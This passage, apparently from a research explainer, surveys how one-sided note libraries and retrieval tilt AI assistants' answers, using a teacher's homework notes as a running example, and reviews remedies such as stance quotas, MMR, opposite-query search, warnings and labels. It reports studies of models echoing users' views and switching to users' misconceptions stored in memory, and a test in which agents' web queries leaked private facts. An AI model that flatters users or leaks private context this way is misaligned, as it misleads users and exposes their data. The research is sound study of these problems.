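Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from an internet debating forum. The same model played an authority that these simulated people consulted and that drew its views from theirs. On all four topics, opinions gathered near one end of the scale. The result may partly reflect that one model's tendencies, and the simulated people received no new evidence.

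The researchers analysed a year of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in people's messages were, mainly in messages about morality, politics and religion. Over the year, the variety of ideas on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates they could examine, which is consistent with newer models repeating users' own ideas back to them.

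Other changes at the same time could also explain the pattern, and the researchers describe the evidence as preliminary. When they followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. The measures also track the range of ideas people raised, not which side they took, so someone could ask about fewer subjects and still change their mind about homework.

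## Can a change in what is retrieved restore the missing side?

Retrieving different passages can restore the missing side if the user has saved some of it. If she has saved none, the assistant has to look outside her library, which somewhat reduces her privacy and her control over source quality. In both cases, the software also needs a rule for how much space to give each side, and an even split is sometimes wrong.

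### Two for, two against and one neutral

The most direct remedy is to reserve places in the prompt for each side. Yang and colleagues, who found that one-sided documents tilted the answers of five models, tested a balancing step between the search and the model. The search returns 50 documents in order of relevance, and a small classifier labels each of the top 20 as supporting, opposing or neutral on the question. The balancing step then takes the top two supporting documents, the top two opposing ones and the top neutral one. If a place is still empty, it looks through documents 21 to 50, and if none there fits, it takes the next most relevant document whatever its stance.

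The full version also adds a prompt warning that the documents may be unbalanced. The table gives the stance scores for Claude Opus 4.8. A score of 0 means that supporting and opposing answers cancel out.

| Added documents | No balancing | Quota alone | Quota and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.9%, supporting | +0.230 | +0.086 | +0.014 |
| 18.9%, supporting | +0.373 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| 11.9%, opposing | −0.197 | +0.024 | −0.024 |
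| 18.9%, opposing | −0.325 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

Most of the reduction in lean came from the quota. With the warning added, the researchers detected no lean in either direction at any of the four shares they tested. The four other models' scores also moved close to 0, although three of them still leaned slightly towards the claim when the added documents supported it. These scores are averages over 210 questions, and one-sided answers to different questions can cancel out, so a score near 0 doesn't show that each answer was balanced.

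Balancing didn't seem to make answers worse when there was nothing to correct. On the original collection, with no added documents, GPT-5.4 rated coverage of the arguments at 4.51 out of 5 with the full version and 4.00 without it. Relevance rose from 4.72 to 4.88, while accuracy and support from the sources barely changed. Two people who rated 50 pairs of answers also preferred the balanced ones on average. However, all the questions were contested, with a real case on both sides.

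Labelling the documents takes little time. For 20 documents, it took 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, about 1.5% of the time the model needed to write an answer. On an ordinary processor, it took about a second, or 16%, and nearly four seconds when the classifier read all 50 documents.

The classifier's mistakes are a bigger concern. The classifier labelled 90.5% of the added documents correctly and rarely misjudged neutral ones, so it mostly erred by mistaking one side for the other. For 23% to 31% of questions, at least one of the five chosen documents had the wrong label. Answers to those questions leaned detectably more than the other answers in only one of six comparisons, but the groups were small.

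A classifier can mistake a supporting document for an opposing one. In one case, the question was whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote, and two documents supported the machines by attacking online voting. The classifier put both in the places reserved for opponents, apparently because of their hostile tone. The model therefore received four supporting documents, one neutral one and no opposing ones. In the same way, an article in a teacher's library that defends homework by attacking evening screen time could take a place meant for homework's critics.

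### A library of ten and five, and one of fifteen and none

The teacher has 10 findings for her claim that homework does little for young children, 5 against it and no neutral ones. The quota takes two from each side, then adds the highest-ranked finding left over. If all 15 match her question equally well, the fifth finding will support her claim 83% of the time, so the model usually receives three findings for it and two against. The quota guarantees at least two opposing findings, whereas 43% of random lists of five would contain one or none.

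Suppose instead that she had saved 15 supporting findings and no opposing ones. The classifier would find nothing for the two opposing places, even further down the list, so the software would fill them with more supporting findings and the model would get the same kind of list as before. Yang and colleagues never had this problem because their collection covered both sides of every topic. They failed to fill the quota in only 10 of 420 cases, and each time only the neutral document was missing.

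A library with an empty side is more likely on a narrow subject. If the teacher saves one opposing finding in ten and 50 exist, the probability that she has none is

$$0.9^{50}\approx0.005$$

but if only 10 exist, it is

$$0.9^{10}\approx0.35$$

Quotas are therefore most likely to fail on obscure subjects, where the model is also less likely to know the other side from its training.

### Varied passages can still agree

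An older method tries to make a list of results less repetitive, without considering stance. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed choosing passages that are relevant to the question and different from those already chosen. Their criterion, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks passages one at a time:

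$$d^{*}=\arg\max_{d\in R\setminus S}\left[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}(d,d_j)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ is the set of candidates and $S$ is the set already chosen. Each remaining candidate $d$ scores higher the more similar it is to the question, and lower the more similar it is to the closest passage in $S$. $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much relevance counts compared with novelty.

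MMR should help with a library that holds the same study in several forms, because they will resemble one another. It is less reliable at finding the other side. Suppose the first passage chosen reports that homework made no difference to test scores, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. With some invented similarity scores, the next choice might look like this:

| Candidate | Similarity to question | Similarity to first passage | MMR score |
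|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer about the same study | 0.80 | 0.95 | −0.075 |
| Study in which homework raised test scores | 0.78 | 0.85 | −0.035 |
| Article blaming homework for family arguments | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.100 |

MMR correctly rejects the repeat, but it then picks another article against homework. It passes over the study with the opposite result because that study discusses the same tests in the same vocabulary. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to MMR in general.

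Yang and colleagues compared the methods at the highest share of added documents, without the warning in the prompt:

| How the five documents were chosen | Added documents support the claim | Added documents oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Five at random from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| MMR | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Stance quota | +0.153 | +0.038 |

MMR was better than random choice. When the added documents supported the claim, it was not detectably worse than the quota. When they opposed the claim, the quota was clearly better because it also reserved places for documents on the other side, even though MMR included slightly fewer of the added documents (0.90 per list, compared with 0.99 for the quota).

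Chen and Choi found similarly uneven results for MMR. It improved the coverage of different perspectives in four of eight combinations of search model and collection, but in all eight it lowered the share of results that contained any relevant perspective.

Agrawal and colleagues instead aim for retrieved opinions that match the mix in the whole collection. Before the search begins, a language model labels each document with the subject of its opinion, whether that opinion is positive, and how strong it is. On forums for online sellers and on hotel reviews, the system reduced the mismatch between the retrieved opinions and the full collection by 18% to 48%. In blind comparisons on the forum questions, people preferred the system's answers 79.2% of the time.

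That target makes sense for hotel reviews, because the question is what guests thought. It would also suit the teacher if she asked what her saved articles say. But if she asks whether homework works, a perfect match would reproduce the two-to-one split in her library.

### Asking the opposite question

Search results tend to lean towards whatever the question assumes, so an assistant can also search with the opposite assumption. *Typed-RAG* (2025) has a language model name two to five perspectives on a debate question and write a deliberately biased query for each. The assistant searches with all of them, and the model writes a balanced answer from the results. If the teacher asked why homework is bad for young children, the assistant would also search for how it helps them.

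Chen and Choi tested a version of this in which GPT-4 wrote the perspectives and the software took results from each search in turn. Coverage improved in six of the eight combinations, but the gains were modest. In the combination that started with the best coverage, the share of questions with every perspective in the top five rose from 30.6% to 33.7%. They attribute part of the improvement to the search models' tendency to retrieve passages that agree with the query.

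Another approach changes the question's vector instead of its wording. *Beyond Relevance* (2024) describes a projection that makes the similarity score depend on a stated perspective, such as supporting or opposing. It is meant to address a weakness of embedding models, which often return arguments for the wrong side when a request asks for a specific side.

An agent can also search for opposing evidence itself. Xiao and Yu gave agents a wrong guess from the user and added an instruction to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. Qwen3-Next's accuracy rose by 23 points, and it opened opposing documents much more often. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, though it opened hardly any more of them, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used the evidence. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing documents 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.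 A developer would have to test such an instruction on each model, because finding opposing evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer.

Within the teacher's library, a quota is more reliable than an opposite search because it guarantees her two opposing findings. The opposite search works better outside the library, where there may be thousands of documents, too many for a classifier to process.

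### Do broader results change what people believe?

Leung and Urminsky tested whether people would learn from broader results than they had asked for. In one experiment, 333 people typed their own queries about caffeine and health into a custom search engine. Without telling them, the researchers showed each person Google results for their own query, for caffeine's risks, for its benefits or for both. People who saw results for benefits ended up with the most positive views of caffeine, followed by those who saw results for both. People who saw results for risks or for their own queries had the most negative views.

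Three further experiments compared ordinary results with broader ones. Higher numbers in the table mean more positive beliefs about caffeine or about how thinking abilities change with age.

| Subject and tool | People | Ordinary results | Broader results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Age and thinking, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

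The broader caffeine list alternated between results for the person's own query and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The researchers instructed the broader chatbot to answer the person's own question with several perspectives, including pros and cons. In all four experiments, people found broader results about as useful and relevant as ordinary ones. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

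This is good evidence that an assistant can broaden its answers without annoying its users. It doesn't show that users' beliefs became more accurate, since the researchers measured only whether they changed. The researchers also warn that the effect may be weaker when people hold strong views, so a teacher who has already stopped setting homework may be harder to persuade.

The experiments also depended on material from outside any personal collection. The search engine used Google, and the chatbot could use what it had learned in training. The same broad query, run on a library with 15 items on the teacher's side and none on the other, would return only the teacher's side.

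### Going outside the library

Google's NotebookLM already has a Discover button that finds web sources on a topic the user describes (Bignell, *New in NotebookLM*, 2025). The user can choose which sources to add (Google, *updates to sources for NotebookLM and NotebookLMPlus*, 2025).

When the user chooses which outside results to save, her saving habit affects the library again. Suppose the teacher has 15 supporting findings and no opposing ones, and a search offers her six of each. If she saves four supporting findings and two opposing ones, her library will hold 19 and 2. It is still very lopsided, but it now has the two opposing findings that the quota requires. An assistant could avoid the problem by using the outside results in its answer without asking her to save them first.

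An assistant that also searches the web would use sources the user hasn't vetted. She may have saved only peer-reviewed studies, while a web search might return a tutoring company's blog. Restricting the search to more reliable sources can leave gaps. Wikipedia, for example, covered every perspective on only 63% of Chen and Choi's questions, compared with 89% for their web collection. Leung and Urminsky point out that on subjects with a lot of misinformation, broader results would expose some users to more of it, while diluting it for others.

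Searching the web can also reveal what is in the notes. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MosaicLeaks* with 1,001 chains of questions, most of which required an agent to alternate between a company's private documents and the web. A second model saw only the agent's web queries and tried to work out private facts. Queries that look harmless separately can together reveal a fact. For example, an agent might search twice for a supermarket's growth in online traffic and then search for something else involving the figure 15%. An observer could guess that traffic grew by 15%.

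With one small open model as the agent, the observer learned at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of cases. Adding a privacy warning to the prompt reduced this only to 25.5%, and training the agent to answer more questions correctly raised it to 51.8%. Training it for both accuracy and privacy reduced leaks to 6.5% while improving accuracy. When the software also removed every name from the queries, leaks fell to 1.1%, but the agent answered somewhat fewer questions correctly.

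The researchers describe this as a stress test, because the observer saw every query and the tasks encouraged queries containing private details. A search for the other side of a public debate needs far less private information. The assistant can write "benefits of homework for young children" from the teacher's question alone. The privacy risk is greater if it adds details from her notes, such as a pupil's diagnosis or the name of her school. Even a plain query can be sensitive if it is about the user's own illness.

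Some people use these assistants to get answers only from a chosen set of sources. If a teacher is summarising 15 set readings for a course, adding a sixteenth study from the web is a mistake, however good the study is. Searching the web therefore suits questions about the world better than questions about the notes, and the assistant has to recognise which kind the user is asking.

### When an even split misleads

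False balance means presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to the journalistic habit of giving both sides, which suits questions of opinion but can mislead on questions of fact. It also cites research suggesting that a false claim can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies it.

A stance quota can produce false balance. Suppose 90 of 100 findings support a claim, and a careful user saves a fifth of the findings on each side, so she has 18 for and 2 against. A random list of five would include both opposing findings only about 5% of the time. A quota would put both in every answer, alongside two or three of the 18. If one of them was a weak study she had saved to criticise, the quota would still include it, because it selects by stance and not by quality.

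Models may not create false balance by themselves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that three models did not resort to it on scientific consensus when users were sceptical. One, a Llama model, used about three times as much language asserting the consensus. But the experiment changed what the user said, not which documents the model received. Models usually follow their documents closely, so a quota could introduce a false balance that a sceptical user would not.

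A product could apply quotas only to contested questions, which are the only kind Yang and colleagues tested them on. Someone would then have to decide which questions are contested, and people often disagree about that.

Even on contested questions, a quota doesn't show how the evidence is divided. The teacher's library of 10 findings for her claim and 5 against it could come from evenly split research or from research that favours her claim two to one. The quota would give the model almost the same five findings in both cases, so an answer that called the evidence evenly divided would be right only if the research was evenly split.

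## Can instructions, labels or the user's own habits correct the lean?

Instructions, labels and better habits can reduce the lean, but in experiments they usually leave much of it in place. They take little effort, and most of them keep the assistant within the material its user chose. But telling a model to be fair or a reader to be careful doesn't supply the studies missing from the notes.

### Telling the model to be even-handed

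Yang and colleagues tested the warning from their balancing method without the stance quota. They told Claude Opus 4.8 that its documents might be unbalanced and instructed it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side and not let one long or emphatic document drive its conclusion. The model still received the top five search results. The table compares the stance scores.

| Added documents | No remedy | Warning alone | Quota alone |
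|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4%, supporting | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 |
| 18.9%, supporting | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 |
| 14.4%, opposing | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 |
| 18.9%, opposing | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 |

The warning moved the scores 0.019 to 0.130 closer to 0, while the quota moved them 0.186 to 0.287 closer. The warning removed 44% and 31% of the lean when the added documents supported the claim, but only 8% and 10% when they opposed it.

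The researchers don't explain this difference. The warning may make the model slightly less likely to endorse any claim, which would look like a correction only when the documents support the claim. Adding the warning to the quota moved the score towards opposition in all four settings, which fits this explanation. But the changes are small, and they report no margins of error for the warning alone.

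A more permissive prompt might do better. Yang and colleagues' strict basic instructions allowed the model to treat five documents more even-handedly, but didn't allow its answer to include a warning that the documents were too one-sided to settle the question.

A better prompt can't supply missing evidence. Suppose all five passages that the teacher's assistant retrieves report that homework made no difference. If the model has to stay within them, it can soften its conclusion but can't describe opposing studies. It also can't work out how much to soften, because that depends on how selectively she saved. If the teacher added "I save findings I agree with twice as often" to her instructions, a model could in principle make the correction that takes odds of 32 to 1 down to about 1.1 to 1, but few people are likely to know how selectively they save.

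A developer could also tell the model to use what it learned in training. In Jeripity Venkata's test, this instruction sharply reduced most models' reliance on false documents. It would help the teacher if the model had learned the other side of the dispute and she didn't need an answer from her notes alone.

### Storing more than the claim

Changing what the software stores worked better than a warning in Bensal and colleagues' research on memory systems. They tried three remedies on Mem0, the commercial system that had most consistently led models to adopt users' misconceptions:

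- a warning that memories might reflect opinions or misconceptions, with an instruction to judge the question as a neutral observer
- extracting memories from the assistant's replies as well as the user's messages
- replacing Mem0's short memories with summaries of the conversation, at 15% to 25% of its length, that recorded both speakers' positions

The table shows how often the model switched from a correct answer to the user's mistake. The last column gives its score on a separate recall test of 1,986 multiple-choice questions about ten very long conversations.

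| Remedy | Switches, moral questions | Switches, science and medicine | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's replies included | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summaries | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

The warning was the only remedy that lowered recall, though by just one point. The researchers suspect that a general caution may also interfere with the model's use of good memories. Summaries did best on every measure, but they still caused about twice as many switches on moral questions as the full conversation.

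Bensal and colleagues don't recommend putting the two more successful remedies into products as they stand. They relabelled the assistant's replies as the user's messages so that Mem0 would read them. Mem0 then typically stored the mistake and its correction as one contradictory opinion belonging to the user. The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so the researchers expect the summaries to get worse as conversations accumulate. They also tested the remedies only on Mem0.

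Filtering out harmful memories looks harder. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would abandon a correct answer, using the question, the memories or both. Most scored below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the researchers didn't pursue a filter.

By analogy, when the teacher highlights a finding, her note should also include anything that limits it, such as a qualification in the next paragraph. A fuller note would give the date, the study behind the article and her reason for saving it. The date could help the assistant distinguish what she thought in her training year from what she thinks now. If she has changed her mind, she should write that in the note, since most of the harm in Bensal and colleagues' tests disappeared when users admitted their mistake.

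Recording where each note came from would also prevent double counting. In the earlier example, a teacher who selectively saved AI answers for three months reached face-value odds of over 25,000 to 1. If the software recognised those answers as reworkings of her existing notes and didn't count them, the odds would return to 32 to 1, but the original lean would remain.

In The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman and Zhou suggest that knowledge graphs could do some of this work. These store claims as linked records, which can include sources, dates, levels of confidence and conflicting claims. They also warn that someone or something still has to decide what enters the graph and how to summarise it, and that a graph that loses its links to the original evidence could make old assumptions permanent.

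### A label for the reader

The assistant could also label its answers, for example with "Ten of your notes support this, five oppose it, and the assistant searched only your notes." The teacher would then know that she has saved opposing findings, even if the answer barely mentions them.

Research on selection neglect suggests that such a label would help, but not enough. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked people to estimate an average from information selected to resemble what they already believed. A substantial share averaged only the numbers they could see. Further tests suggested that for many of them, the missing numbers didn't come to mind. A label addresses this directly by mentioning what is missing.

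But people can know that something is missing and still fail to allow for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-Sided Evidence*, showed people the arguments from one or both sides of legal disputes. People who saw one side's arguments knew they were incomplete, yet their judgements still leaned towards that side. They were also more confident, and generally less accurate, than people who saw both. Asking people who had seen one side to assess the strength of the other side's case reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

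Leung and Urminsky tested a similar prompt with web searches. They assigned 431 people to search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Before searching, half considered how their beliefs might have differed if they had used the opposite search term. The others got this question only after giving their opinions. In that group, people who searched for benefits ended up 1.67 points more positive about caffeine than people who searched for risks. Among those who considered the question first, the gap was 0.87 points.

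The researchers call this limited efficacy, but a single question that cuts the gap by about half seems worth asking. A label might help less, because readers can skip it, while participants had to think about the opposite search.

The teacher's library shows how much could remain. At face value, her 10 supporting and 5 opposing findings double the odds five times over. If a label led her to discount half of that, she would reach

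$$2^{2.5}\approx5.7$$

or odds of 5.7 to 1, which is about 85% confidence in a claim on which the research is evenly split. This fits with the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a user who knew that the chatbot selected its facts was still vulnerable.

The label probably belongs above the answer, because Leung and Urminsky's prompt worked when people saw it before their search. Counts such as "ten support, five oppose" could backfire because they look like poll results. Adding "You chose these notes, so the split may not match the research" would at least explain why the counts aren't a poll.

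The counts would also contain errors, since a classifier as accurate as Yang and colleagues' would mislabel one or two of the 15 notes. If every error put a note on the opposite side, the average count for the teacher's library would be about 9.5 to 5.5, slightly more balanced than the true split. Real notes may be harder to classify than the short, clearly one-sided documents in that experiment.

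A label might be most useful when the notes contain nothing on one side of a question. A label such as "None of your notes oppose this" gives the teacher a clear reason to look elsewhere, which would help her more than guessing how far to discount the answer.

### Better habits

Searching again isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, Leung and Urminsky had 130 people rate caffeine and search for its health effects in their own words. Half then did a second search. The correlation between people's initial and final beliefs was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one. The sample is too small to show that the second search tied people more closely to their initial beliefs, but there is no sign that it helped. People may well have brought the same assumptions to both searches.

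Staiman and Zhou recommend more demanding routines. They warn that a standing instruction such as "challenge my assumptions" can end up producing a ritual paragraph of mild caveats, and that a less flattering assistant can still accept the user's framing. Their article reports no tests of the routines, but other experiments are relevant to some of them.

A user can ask a question before revealing which answer they favour, then reveal it and ask whether the analysis changes. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, a wrong guess from the user made most of the models less accurate, which supports withholding the view at first. If a teacher is asking about homework, revealing her view afterwards gives her a rough check for sycophancy, because her opinion adds no evidence. But if the search of her notes returns "homework is mostly busywork", the model has her view before she states it.

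Staiman and Zhou also suggest asking for the strongest case against your interpretation and for the evidence that would change the conclusion. A similar instruction had mixed results in Xiao and Yu's tests. A longer version uses separate conversations for an advocate, a sceptic and an auditor, so that the sceptic doesn't inherit the advocate's reasoning. With the teacher's notes, all three would still read the same 15 findings. The sceptic could make better use of the 5 opposing ones but couldn't use the 45 the teacher never saved.

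For someone with a library of notes, the most informative routine is probably to compare answers given with and without them. The teacher could ask the same question once with her notes and once in a temporary chat that can't see them. If only the answer with notes is firmly against homework, the notes are the likely reason. Jain and colleagues used the same method when they compared models' answers with and without students' conversations. Staiman and Zhou advise checking whether the sources, uncertainty and conclusions differ, not just the tone. It would also help to repeat each version a few times, because a model can answer the same question differently by chance.

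This comparison can show that the notes changed the answer, but not which answer is right. On an obscure subject, the answer without notes could easily be worse.

Staiman and Zhou also recommend reviewing saved memories to remove outdated claims and find opinions that the system has turned into facts. Pruning a whole library is riskier because the user may apply the same preferences as when she built it. If the teacher deleted 2 of her 10 supporting findings and 2 of her 5 opposing ones, the ratio would rise from 2:1 to about 2.7:1.

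Their last suggestion is to keep colleagues and other experts involved. This could work especially well if people who disagree combine their libraries. Suppose the teacher saves 20% of findings for her claim and 10% of those against, while a colleague with the opposite view saves 10% and 20%. If they choose independently from the same research, the chance that at least one of them saves any given finding is

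$$1-0.8\times0.9=0.28$$

whichever side it supports. On average, their combined library would have the same balance as the research, even though neither of them saves impartially. With 50 findings on each side, it would hold about 14 for and 14 against.

A colleague who shared the teacher's habit would hardly help. Their combined library would contain 36% of the supporting findings and 19% of the opposing ones, which is still almost two to one. The method also depends on the two habits being roughly equal and opposite, and on both people seeing a fair range of the research.

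### What developers ask of their models

Developers could build some of these safeguards into a model's normal behaviour. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced new guidance on 29 October 2026 for the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of the spec's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

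A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec covers context from memories, files, past conversations and tools, according to KIberblick's German article *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Under the section, a model "should not use or mention context merely because it is available". It should weigh the benefits of using context against risks such as outdated or misread information, and distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. If they ask how the model used their context, it should answer fully and accurately.

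Under these rules, the teacher should get a truthful reply if she asks which notes an answer used and which side they supported. But she would have to think to ask, and Enke's results suggest that many people wouldn't. KIberblick describes no rule that covers files that are accurate, current and relevant but all support one side.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another part of the guidance that comes closer. It tells models to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and to help the user reflect without deciding for them. An assistant that followed this could mention that the teacher's notes lean one way, then let her decide whether to look further.

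Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A one-sided library is a fairly difficult case, because being faithful to the teacher's intent could mean keeping strictly to her sources, as she asked, or telling her that they are unbalanced.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) addresses selection more directly. It says that Claude's confidence should match the evidence and that Claude should not create false impressions, even through true statements or selective emphasis. An answer that hid the teacher's five opposing findings would seem to break this last rule. It is less clear how the rule applies if all 15 of her findings take one side and Claude reports them accurately. Claude wouldn't have selected the evidence, but she could still form a false impression.

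These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Companies that build products on these models also add their own instructions. If those instructions are as strict as Yang and colleagues' were, the model has little room to warn the teacher about her library.
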